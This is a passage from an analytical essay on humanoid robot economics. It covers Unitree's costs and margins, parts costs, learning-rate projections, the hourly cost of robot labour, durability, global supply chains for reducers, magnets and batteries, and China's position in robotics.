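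Dividing the cost of those sales by the number of robots gives a production cost of about 61,300 yuan ($8,900) each. Unitree's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs but before research, marketing and administration, was therefore 63%. eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public* reported that margins improved to nearly 60% while prices dropped, but that figure covers the whole company, including its four-legged robots. The margin on humanoids fell from 69% in 2024 to 63% in 2025.

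The average price fell by 94,000 yuan between those two years, while the cost of making a robot fell by 19,000 yuan. Cheaper production therefore explains about a fifth of the fall in price, and the rest came out of Unitree's profit on each robot. Unitree attributes the lower price partly to the smaller G1 making up more of its sales and partly to price cuts it made as competitors entered the market.

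Competition increased in 2026. Unitree's company-wide gross margin fell from 58.4% in the first quarter to 50.6% in the third (Z Finance, 2026, *宇树上市首份季报*), and some humanoid models have become cheaper (胡, 2026, *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%*). If rivals pushed Unitree's margin down to 20%, a robot that costs $8,900 to make would sell for about $11,000 without any improvement in manufacturing.

Prices may not fall quite that far, because makers also have to pay for software development. Unitree spent 19% of its third-quarter revenue on research, mostly on AI models, computing and staff. A maker that sold its robots at close to cost would have to recover this money through subscriptions, which customers would pay every year.

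Research and education brought in 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue, according to eWeek, so most of that money didn't come from employers buying a workforce. The company's largest customer in 2025, a European buyer, spent 52.9 million yuan across all Unitree products, enough for only about 320 humanoids at the average price. A laboratory will pay $24,000 for a robot that does no useful work, so we can't infer from that price what a factory would pay.

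### What the parts cost

A bill of materials is the total cost of the parts in one machine. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* gives each group of parts' share of that cost in a typical humanoid. The best-known total is for Optimus Gen 2, an earlier version of Tesla's robot. Morgan Stanley put it at about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and nearly $130,000 without them, according to Trader Joe's *Humanoid Buy #2* (2026). The table applies McKinsey's shares to the $46,000 total.

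| Group of parts | Share of the bill | In a $46,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% | $18,400–27,600 |
| Cameras and other sensors | 10–20% | $4,600–9,200 |
| Computer and control electronics | 10–15% | $4,600–6,900 |
| Structure | 5–10% | $2,300–4,600 |
| Battery | 5–10% | $2,300–4,600 |

Wiring, cooling and other items make up the rest. Hands don't have a row because they consist largely of actuators and sensors. *Understanding the Costs Behind Tesla's Humanoid Robot Optimus* (Miller, 2026) cites an estimate by body part, in which the two hands cost about $9,500 and the legs and related hardware about $21,000, out of a total of $55,000. Estimates for the same robot therefore differ by $9,000 even before any change of suppliers.

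RoboHorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026) repeats the comparison, with $131,000 for the version without Chinese parts, and credits it to an analysis that McKinsey cited. This is almost certainly the same Morgan Stanley estimate, so it isn't independent confirmation. The ratio of nearly three to one also reflects 2025 prices. Suppliers outside China charge a lot partly because they make few robot parts, and their prices would drop if orders grew.

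McKinsey's cost shares can't simply be applied to the $131,000 robot, because actuators probably account for more than their usual share of the extra $85,000. According to RoboHorizon, China makes 90% of the permanent magnets used in humanoids and 40% of the precision bearings and encoders (sensors that measure a joint's angle). Most of these parts go into actuators.

Tesla wants to make Optimus for $20,000. Analysts warned in 2025 that this might be impossible without Chinese suppliers, as Sun reported in the South China Morning Post. Even with them, the parts would have to cost less than half of what Morgan Stanley estimates.

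Unitree spends $8,900 to make a robot, about a fifth of what the parts for Optimus cost, mainly because its robots are simpler. Most are smaller than a person, and few have hands as complex as Optimus's. Unitree also designs and makes its own motors, gears and joints, and it uses many of the same components in its four-legged robots, which sell in much larger numbers.

Materials made up 82% of Unitree's production costs in 2025, factory overheads 10% and direct labour 8%. Workers do most of the assembly by hand, and the company's machinery was worth 11 million yuan ($1.6 million) at the end of the year. If robots assembled Unitree's robots for free, production costs would fall by about 8%, which weakens the case for Musk's "infinite money glitch", at least for now. Larger savings would require robots to do the suppliers' work too, such as cutting gears and winding motors.

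### Learning rates

A learning rate is the percentage by which the cost of a unit falls each time cumulative production doubles. The important word is "doubles". Going from 50,000 robots to 100,000 cuts the cost by the same percentage as going from 5 million to 10 million, though the second step takes a hundred times as many robots. If *b* is the learning rate, the cost after production has grown from *N*₀ to *N* is

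cost = starting cost × (1 − *b*)^log₂(*N*/*N*₀).

Suppose a robot costs $25,000 when the industry has made 50,000 of them, roughly the situation at the end of 2026, and the learning rate is 15%. Reaching 5 million robots is a 100-fold increase, or about 6.6 doublings. The cost falls to 0.85^6.6, or 34%, of its starting value, about $8,500.

The robot would cost about $5,700 at Todd's 20% rate and about $12,400 at 10%. The date depends on sales growth. The industry will pass 5 million robots in 2033 if sales grow by 80% a year, as in Roland Berger's baseline, or in 2038 if they grow by 34%, as Interact Analysis expects.

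Unitree's accounts allow a rough check on the 15%. Its cost per humanoid fell by about 23% in 2025, while the total number it had sold rose from 417 to 5,632, or 3.8 doublings. That is a fall of only 7% per doubling. But Unitree's humanoids share parts with its four-legged robots, so it had already gained much of the relevant experience. Counting all the legged robots it has sold since the start of 2023, the total doubled 1.9 times, which gives a fall of about 13% per doubling. Neither figure is reliable, because both cover a single year in which the mix of models changed. Together they make 15% look possible but slightly optimistic.

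Past price falls don't settle the question either. The 40% drop in a year that Goldman Sachs reported in early 2024 was at least double what its analysts had expected. But that is a rate per year, not per doubling, and it came mainly from cheaper components, a wider choice of suppliers and better designs. Some of these gains can be made only once, such as replacing an expensive imported gear with a cheaper one.

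Not every part will follow the same cost curve, either. Actuators and hands have the most room to get cheaper, because nobody has yet made robot joints by the hundred million. Batteries, cameras and computer chips already sell in huge numbers for phones and cars, so supplying even a million robots would add little to manufacturers' experience. The prices of magnets, copper and aluminium can rise as well as fall, and strong demand from robot makers would push them up. Goldman's analysts found that some precision parts need special grinding machines that are in short supply, so the cost of these parts could stay high until suppliers buy more machines.

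If half of the $25,000 cost falls by 15% with each doubling of production and the other half doesn't fall at all, the robot costs about $16,700 at 5 million units, about twice the figure in the simple calculation. If the second half falls by 5% per doubling, the robot costs about $13,100. As production grows, the parts whose cost falls slowly or not at all make up more of the total cost, so the total falls by a smaller percentage with each doubling.

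Morgan Stanley's long-range forecast assumes much slower progress, with the cost of a humanoid in rich countries falling from about $200,000 in 2024 to $150,000 by 2028 and $50,000 in 2050. Buyers in 2026 already pay far less for the average humanoid, although most of those machines are smaller and less capable than the ones the bank had in mind.

### The cost of a human-equivalent hour

A cheap robot isn't necessarily cheap labour. To compare it with a worker, an employer needs the cost of a human-equivalent hour:

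cost = [(yearly capital + yearly maintenance) ÷ hours run per year + energy + supervision] ÷ speed relative to a person.

If a robot costs $25,000, lasts three years and needs 15% of its price in maintenance each year, its capital cost is $8,333 a year and its maintenance cost is $3,750. Running it 4,000 hours a year, or about 11 hours a day, brings the total to $3.02 an hour. Electricity adds only about five cents an hour if the robot draws half a kilowatt at the price Unitree pays for power.

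Suppose one attendant, who costs $30 an hour, looks after ten robots. This adds $3 to each robot-hour, for a total of $6.07. If the robots work at half human speed, the work a person does in an hour costs about $12.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The machine cost includes capital, maintenance and electricity.

| Change to the example | Machine cost per hour | Supervision per hour | Cost of a human-equivalent hour |
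|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.07 | $3.00 | $12 |
| Price falls to $12,500 | $1.56 | $3.00 | $9 |
| Robot and repairs are free | $0.05 | $3.00 | $6 |
| One attendant per 20 robots | $3.07 | $1.50 | $9 |
| One attendant per 2 robots | $3.07 | $15.00 | $36 |
| Robot matches human speed | $3.07 | $3.00 | $6 |
| Robot works at a quarter of human speed | $3.07 | $3.00 | $24 |
| Robot runs 2,000 hours a year | $6.09 | $3.00 | $18 |
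| Price is $46,000 | $5.61 | $3.00 | $17 |
| Price is $131,000 | $15.88 | $3.00 | $38 |

Once a robot costs about $25,000, its speed and supervision matter more than its price. Halving the price saves no more than doubling the number of robots per attendant, and matching human speed saves as much as getting the robot for free. The last two rows show that price still matters when the robot is more expensive. A robot sold for what Optimus's parts would cost without Chinese suppliers would be more expensive than a $30-an-hour worker, even with one attendant for ten machines.

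With one attendant per two robots, the employer would save no wages, however cheap the robots were. Two robots at half human speed produce as much as one person, and they need one person to look after them. A robot can pay for itself only if its speed, as a fraction of a person's, is greater than the fraction of an attendant it needs. Loki's cleaning robots take out rubbish at a tenth of human speed, so one attendant would have to manage more than ten of them to save any labour on that job.

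The break-even wage is the wage above which a robot is cheaper than the worker it replaces. If the attendant earns the same wage as that worker, it equals the machine cost per hour divided by the robot's speed as a fraction of a human's minus the fraction of an attendant's time the robot needs. In the example, that is $3.07 ÷ (0.5 − 0.1), or about $7.70 an hour. It rises to $12.30 with one attendant for every four robots, and to about $20 with one for every ten robots working at a quarter of human speed. Robots that slow could still make sense in an American warehouse, but not in most countries where factories pay low wages.

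One attendant per ten robots already assumes about 99.9% reliability, which very few robots that do varied work achieve. Robots that haven't learned to work that reliably need more attendants, so attendants' wages, which look like a minor item in the formula, add more to the cost of each hour of work.

Computing can also cost more than anything in the table. The example assumes that the robot runs its own network on a computer included in its price. On Playground's hardest tasks with real robots, the leading language model's computing costs about $230 an hour. A robot run this way costs far more per hour than a person, whatever its purchase price. Computing costs will probably fall, and developers can train a smaller network to copy the larger one, but the low costs of the cheapest robots may not apply to the best demonstrations.

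The formula leaves out some costs that every factory pays. Installing the robots, fencing them off and training staff could easily add thousands of dollars per machine at a small site. The formula also omits interest on the purchase, though this is modest over three years.

### Testing the $2 hour

The summary of Roland Berger's study doesn't give the assumptions behind its figure of $2 an hour, but the formula shows what they would have to be.

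The $2 figure is plausible as the cost of running a robot for an hour. A $25,000 robot that lasts three years, with annual maintenance at 15% of its price, costs about $2 an hour if it runs 6,000 hours a year, or more than 16 hours a day. But if it works at half human speed, matching an hour of human work costs $4, and adding one attendant for every ten robots raises that to about $10. If "operating cost" excludes the purchase price, as it often does in business, $2 is easier to reach but less informative.

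An hour of robot work equal to a human's would cost $2 only if nearly everything improved at once. A $25,000 robot would have to last five years, work 7,000 hours a year and match human speed. That would leave about 70 cents an hour for supervision, so one $30-an-hour attendant would have to look after more than 40 robots. Robots may reach this level eventually, but no humanoid is close to it today.

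In August 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated that a humanoid costing $5 an hour could do the work of two people earning $25 an hour each, according to OODA Loop's *1 humanoid robot at $5/hour can do the work of 2 humans*. The $5 is close to the $6.07 in the example, but the two estimates differ on speed. At $5 an hour, a robot that does the work of two people costs $2.50 per human-equivalent hour, while one that works at half human speed costs $10. If Morgan Stanley meant that a robot can work two shifts a day, it counted the long hours twice, because running the robot for more hours is already one of the ways to get its hourly cost down to $5.

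A cost of $10 to $12 an hour would still be well below the $25 in Morgan Stanley's comparison. The forecast could be right about rich countries even if robot work costs more than $2 an hour, but only if robots can do a wide range of jobs at half human speed with little help.

### How long robots last

All these calculations assume that a robot survives years of daily work, and there is hardly any evidence that humanoids do. Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026) reports that Unitree's robots haven't yet reached production work on a large scale. Goldman assumes a working life of five years, and the example assumes three, which is 12,000 hours of work at 4,000 hours a year.

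If the robot lasted five years, the cost of a human-equivalent hour would fall only from $12 to about $10.50. If it wore out in one year, the cost would rise to about $20.

The capital cost of an hour's work also depends on whether robots wear out with time or with use. If the joints are good for only 12,000 hours, a robot that works twice as many hours a year lasts half as long, and the capital cost stays at about $2.10 an hour. Night work, which proponents often say spreads a robot's price over more hours, would then give the owner more output a year from each machine but no cheaper labour. It would save money mainly on robots that become outdated before they wear out.

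Many buyers will probably replace their robots before the hardware wears out. The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell by 36% in one year, and the software changes even faster. A buyer who expects to buy a better and cheaper robot in three years should write off the current one over that period, even if its motors would run for ten years.

Hands are the weakest part. Roland Berger estimates that advanced hands last less than a year in heavy use, and Unitree has told investors that the precision and durability of dexterous hands are still limited. Miller cites an estimate that hands make up 17% of the cost of an Optimus. The same share of a $25,000 robot is about $4,300, more than the example's entire maintenance budget of $3,750. An owner who replaced the hands every year on top of other repairs would pay about $14 for a human-equivalent hour. A simple two-fingered gripper would avoid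 most of this expense, which gives employers another reason to choose one wherever the job allows.

Falls are the other obvious source of damage in robots with legs. Unitree's prospectus describes flexible shells, springs and sliding motor mounts that reduce the peak force of an impact by 30% to 50% and the failure rate of joints and electronics by at least 30%. It also describes joints that technicians can swap quickly. These are useful improvements, but Unitree doesn't give the original failure rate, so an owner can't work out how often the joints and electronics would still fail.

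Batteries limit how many hours a robot can work. A robot that has to charge for as long as it runs can work at most 12 hours a day, just enough for the 4,000 hours in the example. Reaching the 6,000 hours that bring the machine cost down to $2 would require someone, or the robot itself, to swap the battery. Spare batteries are cheap, since the battery accounts for only 5% to 10% of the cost of the parts. But Unitree has warned investors that nobody has yet verified the battery life and durability of general-purpose robots at scale.

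Repair costs look low so far. At the end of 2025 Unitree had set aside 22 million yuan for warranty claims, about 1.3% of that year's revenue, which is less than a tenth of the 15% maintenance rate in the example. But warranties expire, and they cover defects, not ordinary wear. The robots covered also spend most of their time in laboratories, classrooms and shows, so the figure is weak evidence of what it would cost to maintain a robot that lifts boxes eleven hours a day.

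## Who makes the robots and their parts

Chinese companies assemble about 95% of the world's humanoid robots. China also makes most of the magnets and battery cells, but Japan leads in high-grade gears and the United States in computer chips.

McKinsey sorts the parts by how likely they are to run short as production grows. Cameras, standard bearings, ordinary motors and battery cells carry little risk, because suppliers already make them in huge numbers for cars and phones. The risk is highest for precision gears, roller screws, magnets and force sensors. Few companies make these, and robot makers don't order enough of them to pay for new production lines.

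Suppliers also have bigger customers than robot makers. *RFI Response*, a submission to the US Commerce Department by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that if demand changes in a supplier's main market, such as aircraft, the supplier will probably serve that market first. It adds that nobody has comprehensive data on the robot supply chain, so published market shares are rough estimates.

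### Gears and screws

A robot's joints have to turn more slowly and with more force than an electric motor does. A reducer, a set of gears between the motor and the joint, lowers the speed and increases the force. Humanoids such as Tesla's Optimus and UBTech's Walker use harmonic reducers, which are light and have almost no play between the gear teeth.

In a harmonic reducer, the motor turns an oval plug inside a thin, flexible steel cup with teeth on its outer edge. The plug presses the cup's teeth into a rigid ring at two opposite points. The ring has slightly more teeth than the cup, so each turn of the motor shifts the cup by only the difference in the number of teeth. With 200 teeth on the cup and 202 on the ring, the motor turns 100 times to turn the joint once.

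The cup is the hard part to make, because it bends twice with every turn of the motor and mustn't crack. In *来福谐波招股进行中*, a June 2026 release on JCN Newswire, the Chinese maker Laifual advertises a life of more than 10,000 hours, and 10,000 hours at 2,000 turns a minute is 2.4 billion bends. Laifual also promises accuracy to within 15 arcseconds (1/240 of a degree), or about a twentieth of a millimetre at the end of a 70-centimetre arm.

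Japanese companies have worked to such tolerances the longest. IndustryWeek's *The Robotics Supply Chain Already Has Winners and Losers* credits two of them, Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco, with about 70% of the world's precision reducers. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* gives Nabtesco nearly 60% of the gearboxes for medium and large industrial robots and Harmonic Drive 15% of the gearbox market. CSET cites an 80% share for Harmonic Drive, but only for the type of gear it makes.

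That 80% may already be too high, because Chinese makers are expanding faster. According to *人形机器人爆发 谐波减速器国产替代加速* (中财网, 2026), Harmonic Drive can make 3.47 million reducers in 2026 and is adding capacity cautiously. Its Chinese rival Leaderdrive is building plants to make another million a year, and Laifual is expanding toward 800,000. Laifual's monthly capacity roughly tripled from 13,400 in January 2023 to 39,600 in December 2025.

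Laifual sold 21.4% of the harmonic reducers in China's robot market in 2025 but took only 12.9% of the revenue, so its average price was about 40% below the market's. This fits the view that other firms, probably including Japanese ones, still supply the more expensive reducers. China is also updating its national standards for these gears for the first time in more than three decades, according to Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026).

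The supply of harmonic reducers isn't yet limiting humanoid production. Optimus has 28 actuators in its body. If half of them need a harmonic reducer, or 14 per robot, the roughly 45,000 humanoids likely to ship in 2026 would use about 630,000. Harmonic Drive alone could make that many in about ten weeks. But a million humanoids a year would need 14 million reducers, four times the company's entire annual capacity, and it already has other customers.

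Some robot joints are driven by a straight push instead of a rotation. For these, many designers use a planetary roller screw, in which threaded rollers circle a central shaft and convert its rotation into a push. The rollers share the load along many lines of contact, so the screw can take more weight and shock than a ball screw, which carries the load on small steel balls. The threads have to match very closely, or one roller takes most of the load and wears out.

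McKinsey considers roller screws an even more acute risk than harmonic reducers. Sweden's SKF and a few specialised Asian firms make them, delivery is slow, and there are few substitutes. Ball screws are easier to find because machine tools use them too, but they may be getting scarce as well. In a Nikkei Asia article that KrASIA republished in 2026, Michael Perry of Persona AI, a Houston start-up that makes industrial humanoids, said suppliers of ball screws, actuators and batteries were already short of capacity.

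### Motors and magnets

No single country controls the supply of robot motors. Yaskawa and Panasonic in Japan, Siemens and Bosch in Germany, and the Chinese-owned KUKA are among the largest makers of servo motors, which measure their own position and correct it. The American firm Rockwell has about 7% of that market, according to SemiAnalysis. McKinsey estimates that China has about 35% of the world's capacity to make motors, according to China Daily's *Global robot supply chains remain deeply interwoven* (2026).

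McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge* gives each region's share of manufacturing capacity for four parts of a rotating joint. Because McKinsey counts capacity by location, a Japanese-owned plant in China presumably adds to China's share. A dash in the table means that "Elsewhere" includes Germany's share.

| Part | What it does | China | Japan | Germany | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent magnets | create the motor's magnetic field | 90% | 3% | – | 7% |
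| Precision bearings | let the joint turn smoothly | 40% | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| Encoders and position sensors | measure the joint's angle | 40% | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Driver boards and power electronics | control the current to the motor | 30% | 20% | – | 50% |

The magnets are an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron. They need no current to produce a magnetic field, so motors that contain them produce more force for their weight. This matters for walking robots, which have to carry all their motors.

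China is more dominant in making magnets than in mining the rare earths they contain. It mines about 69% of the world's rare earths, the group of metals that includes neodymium. Turning ore into a finished magnet takes around a dozen steps, and few firms outside China do them at scale. SemiAnalysis estimates China's magnet capacity at 250,000 to 275,000 tons a year and expects it to double within about five years.

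The US defence department gave the Australian company Lynas $120 million towards an American plant that should refine about 4,200 tons of rare earths a year. Rare-earth magnets are about 30% rare earth by weight, so the plant could support at most about 14,000 tons of magnets, around 5% of China's capacity. According to Fortune, Musk told investors in 2025 that Chinese restrictions on magnet shipments would delay Tesla's Optimus robot.

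### Hands and sensors

McKinsey counts 50 actuators in the two hands of the third-generation Optimus, while Epoch AI's Denain and Rivière estimated roughly 50 in each hand. On either count, the hands contain more actuators than the rest of the robot. Each actuator has to be small enough to fit in a hand or forearm but strong enough for a firm grip, and the industry has no standard supplier for them. Most humanoid makers therefore design their own actuators or adapt other firms' parts.

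The market for simple grippers is more settled, and German companies such as Schunk, Festo and Schmalz lead it. SemiAnalysis found little sign that Chinese companies export grippers, though it suspects Chinese robot makers produce them for their own machines. If factories choose grippers over five-fingered hands, as Brooks expects, German suppliers would gain and demand for tiny actuators would be much lower.

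Sony of Japan supplies many of the robots' cameras, and the Chinese firm Hesai makes most of their lidar units, which measure distance with laser light. Both are cheap because other industries buy them by the million.

Force sensors don't benefit from car and phone production as some other robot parts do. A six-axis sensor, typically in a robot's wrist or ankle, measures how hard something pushes and twists it in three directions. Technicians have to calibrate these sensors with precise equipment, and little of the work is automated, so a supplier can't expand just by buying more machine tools. ATI Industrial Automation in the United States and OnRobot in Denmark are among the few companies that specialise in them for robots.

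Touch sensors for the fingers are at an even earlier stage. Most come from start-ups and research companies with incompatible designs, and McKinsey sees no dominant design. The touch data that Brooks complains is missing is therefore scarce partly because developers can't easily pool recordings from fingers that sense in different ways.

### Batteries and chips

Chinese companies supply about 80% of the world's battery cells, according to SemiAnalysis. In 2023, China's CATL and BYD had 37% and about 16% of the market for electric-car batteries, while LG Energy Solution of South Korea, the largest maker outside China, had about 13%. Making cells is difficult because small impurities shorten a battery's life.

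Using North American batteries instead of Chinese ones would add little to the price of a humanoid robot. A humanoid typically carries 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours. SemiAnalysis puts Chinese battery packs at about $127 per kilowatt-hour and North American ones 24% higher, which adds at most $122 per robot. Based on McKinsey's cost shares, the battery of a $46,000 robot costs at least $2,300, over four times the price of the same capacity in a Chinese pack. Most of that cost probably comes from making unusual shapes in small batches, since robot batteries have no standard size.

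The United States leads in the computers that run a robot's neural network. Most humanoid makers buy a ready-made module, usually from Nvidia's Jetson series, though Nvidia relies on factories in Taiwan to make its chips. Tesla adapts the computer from its cars, and the American chip designer Qualcomm now sells a processor designed for humanoids. The smaller chips that control motors come largely from European and American firms, including NXP, Infineon, STMicroelectronics and Texas Instruments.

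These chips aren't scarce, at least for robots. McKinsey says the difficulty is combining them, because no supplier sells a safety-certified unit that coordinates the whole robot. Each maker has to write its own software to control 20 to 40 large joints, often making about a thousand corrections a second, and to keep the robot safe when something fails.

Chinese makers can build simpler robots without American chips. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Unitree's G1 no longer contained any American components. But large robot foundation models need far more computing power than walking does, and many Chinese firms still prefer Nvidia for them. In June 2026 Nvidia presented a reference design for researchers that combines its computer and models with a Unitree body.

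### Industrial robots by country

Statistics on ordinary industrial robots are better, and they cover both buyers and makers. Factories installed 603,000 of these robots in 2025, according to Popa (2026), *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*. The country figures come from the IFR.

| Country | Installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 59% |
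| United States | about 38,500 | +12% | 6% |
| Japan | about 36,200 | −19% | 6% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 5% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | 4% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% | 2% |

The table counts robots by where they were installed, so a Japanese arm in a Chinese car plant counts for China. In 2025, Chinese brands sold 195,000 robots in China, or 55% of the market. Their share had risen from 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2024, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*. It fell slightly in 2025 because foreign suppliers' sales there grew by 27%, while Chinese brands' sales grew by 15%.

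Car factories account for part of the drop. They bought 38% more robots than the year before, and Chinese makers supply only 31% of the industry's robots, according to *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026). Food and textile companies, which buy mostly Chinese robots, cut their purchases sharply. But metal and machinery firms, which got 85% of their robots from Chinese makers in 2024, bought 44% more. Foreign brands must therefore have won some customers in industries where Chinese brands had been ahead.

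The four traditional leaders are ABB of Switzerland, Fanuc and Yaskawa of Japan, and KUKA of Germany. CSET cites an estimate that they control 75% of the world market. A share that high no longer seems possible by number of robots, because Chinese brands' sales in China alone make up 32% of world installations. Both figures could hold if IFR counts KUKA as Chinese. The Chinese appliance maker Midea moved to take over KUKA in 2016, and Japan's SoftBank has announced a $5.4 billion purchase of ABB's robotics division.

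China's own production figures are much higher than one would expect from IFR's numbers. *China's Industrial Robot Installations Rose 5% Last Year Amid Global Decline* (Liu, 2025) reports that Chinese factories made 556,000 industrial robots in 2024, while IFR counted about 542,000 installed worldwide that year. China and IFR probably define an industrial robot differently. Grant-Chapman and colleagues also warn that Chinese firms have reasons to exaggerate their robot purchases, since some subsidies depend on them.

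### Why China's robot density fell from 470 to 166

Robot density is the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing workers. In its 2024 edition, IFR put China's density at 470 for 2023, third in the world behind South Korea and Singapore and ahead of Germany (429), Japan (419) and the United States (295). In April 2026, IFR put China's density at 166 for 2024 and ranked it 22nd, behind South Korea (1,220), Germany (449), Japan (446) and the United States (307).

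The stock of robots in Chinese factories grew from about 1.76 million to about 2 million between the two years, but IFR also updated its count of workers with new data from China's National Bureau of Statistics.

*China's Robot Density is Overstated*, a post by the blogger ameliakmichael, pointed out the problem before the revision. A stock of 1.76 million robots and a density of 470 per 10,000 workers imply about 37 million workers. That is close to a figure in China's statistical yearbook that covers only "urban non-private units", a category from the planned economy that leaves out private companies. The 2023 census counted 105 million manufacturing employees, plus 18 million self-employed people.

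The next table applies each worker count to the same 2 million robots.

| Who counts as a manufacturing worker | Workers | Robots per 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of urban non-private units | about 37 million | 540 |
| Employees of all companies | 105 million | 190 |
| Employees and the self-employed | 123 million | 163 |

IFR's new figure of 166 implies about 120 million workers, so it seems to include the self-employed. ameliakmichael's estimate of 167 is almost the same, but it uses 105 million workers and the smaller robot stock of 2023, so the match is partly a coincidence. Other countries' rankings may depend on similar choices. The revision also lowered the world average from 162 to 132, although factories worldwide had added robots.

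Commentators often used the old ranking to argue that China had overtaken the West in automation. Jeff Burnstein, head of the American trade group Association for Advancing Automation, still expects China to climb quickly at its current pace, according to Demaitre (2026), in *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*. Relative to the size of its manufacturing workforce, however, China installed robots at about the same rate as the United States in 2025, with about 29 for every 10,000 workers compared with about 30. China's density is growing faster in percentage terms because it starts from a lower level, and American factories probably have more old robots to replace.

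Robot density helps show how automated a typical factory is, but it is a poor guide to a country's ability to make robots, which depends more on how many robots its companies build in total and on the suppliers they have access to.

### The supplier clusters

Humanoid robot makers in Shenzhen and in the Yangtze delta cities of Hangzhou, Ningbo and Suzhou can often buy motors, circuit boards, gears, sensors and batteries nearby, according to a McKinsey finding reported by China Daily, a state-owned newspaper.

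Most of these firms started out making other things. An electric car needs motors, magnets, bearings, batteries and power electronics, and a company that makes them for cars can adapt them for robots. Press reports name Sanhua, Joyson and Tuopu, all experienced car-parts companies from Zhejiang province, as likely suppliers for Optimus. The phone makers Xiaomi and Huawei, which learned to cut costs by developing their own components, are also working on humanoids. Foreign-owned robot factories in China set up many of the supply chains that Chinese makers later used.

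Drones are one example of how a manufacturing cluster can help product design. GoPro, a Californian camera maker, launched its Karma drone in 2016 and did most of its manufacturing in Asia. SemiAnalysis thinks each new version took several weeks because GoPro's engineers had to send designs abroad and wait for the results. Its rival DJI, in Shenzhen, could get parts from nearby factories within hours. DJI's drone was cheaper, flew 50% longer on a charge and could avoid obstacles. GoPro recalled the Karma because it sometimes lost power in flight, and later stopped making drones.

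A team that waits three days for each new part can test about 120 versions in a year, compared with about 17 for a team that waits three weeks. Fast delivery matters especially for humanoids because engineers often find out why a joint fails only by running it until it breaks.

But GoPro had factories in China too, without engineers beside them. A foreign company could get much of the same advantage by designing its robots near Chinese suppliers, or by building up suppliers near its engineers at home, which is slower and more expensive. DJI also had a head start and a much larger drone business, so speed of redesign was only one reason it won.

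American researchers already depend on robots made by this system. Burnstein's association looked at 31 papers led by US universities that used humanoid or four-legged robots, and 28 of them used robots from Unitree, according to KrASIA.

### Building without Chinese parts

In June 2026 the New York Times published an article that The Business Times in Singapore ran as *Why it's nearly impossible to build a robot without China*. Forbes disagreed, according to humanoid.guide's *US humanoid supply chain push tests China dependence*. Forbes's main example was 1X, the maker of the household humanoid Neo, which designs and produces its own motors and other critical components in Hayward, California. Figure AI is also bringing more of its production in-house.

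Making parts in-house puts engineers next to the production line, as in Shenzhen. It is expensive at first because one company pays for all the tooling and can spread the cost only over its own robots, while a specialist supplier can spread it over many customers.

SemiAnalysis found that a robot arm cost about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China. The arm was similar to the UR5e, a small model made by Universal Robots of Denmark. SemiAnalysis wrote its analysis as a call for the United States to act, so it had a reason to stress the gap. But Morgan Stanley estimated an even wider gap for Optimus, a far more complex machine, whose parts would cost nearly three times as much without Chinese suppliers.

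Even the more expensive arm would use Chinese inputs. Under US labelling rules, a company can buy Chinese materials, process them enough to count as a new product, and sell the result as American. SemiAnalysis found that many "Made in USA" components rely on China in this way and have no alternative source at scale.

A maker willing to buy from other countries has an easier task. Japan can supply gears, Germany bearings and South Korea battery cells, usually at a higher price. Magnets are the hardest part to replace because carmakers and other large buyers already compete for the supply from outside China, and SemiAnalysis estimates that a new producer needs five to ten years to reach high volume. Humanoids would add little to that demand. If each contained 3 kilograms of magnets, all the humanoids shipped in 2026 would need about 135 tons, less than 1% of the capacity outside China.

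## Whether making the robots decides who leads

Leading in robots could mean selling the most, earning the most from them, using the most, or being able to keep building them through a war or trade dispute. No country comes first on all of these.

China is far ahead on sales. Five of its companies ship 74% of the world's humanoids, according to industry figures in *China tech war expands to humanoid robots*. Its robot makers' profits are much weaker. In the first half of 2026 Unitree made a profit of 274 million yuan ($40 million), but UBTech, Rokae and Dobot, which also sell other kinds of robot, together lost about 526 million yuan, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Robot Makers’ Profits Remain Under Pressure in First Half* (2026). Nvidia earns about $10 billion a year in revenue from physical AI, about six times the likely 2026 revenue of all the world's humanoid makers, though Nvidia's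 figure includes chips for cars.

China also has the most industrial robots at work, but South Korea has about seven times as many per manufacturing worker. Nobody has a secure supply of parts, because American makers need Chinese magnets and Chinese makers want American chips. Armies are also interested in humanoids. Norinco, a Chinese state-backed arms company, has built one that appears in footage to crawl under barbed wire and drop a mock explosive charge. An army that loses robots in battle needs replacements quickly, so factory capacity would matter more to it than profit.

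### The argument from factories

People who expect China to lead usually point to its factories. Making robots in high volume lowers their cost, speeds up redesign and gives staff know-how that a latecomer can't buy. AgiBot, which had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, says that building a prototype and setting up supply chains, quality control and maintenance are "entirely separate challenges" (Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026)). AgiBot has an interest in saying so, but Tesla's repeated delays with Optimus support the point.

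People also carry know-how from one industry to another. Wang Xingxing worked briefly at the drone maker DJI before he founded Unitree in 2016.

Chetan Ahya, Morgan Stanley's chief Asia economist, expects robots to follow electric vehicles as a major Chinese export. "China has a track record of spotting the next big growth areas early," he wrote in a report that Scott describes in *Humanoid robots to drive next leg of China's export dominance*. Solar panels, batteries and drones are good tests of his argument because China became the leading producer of all three.

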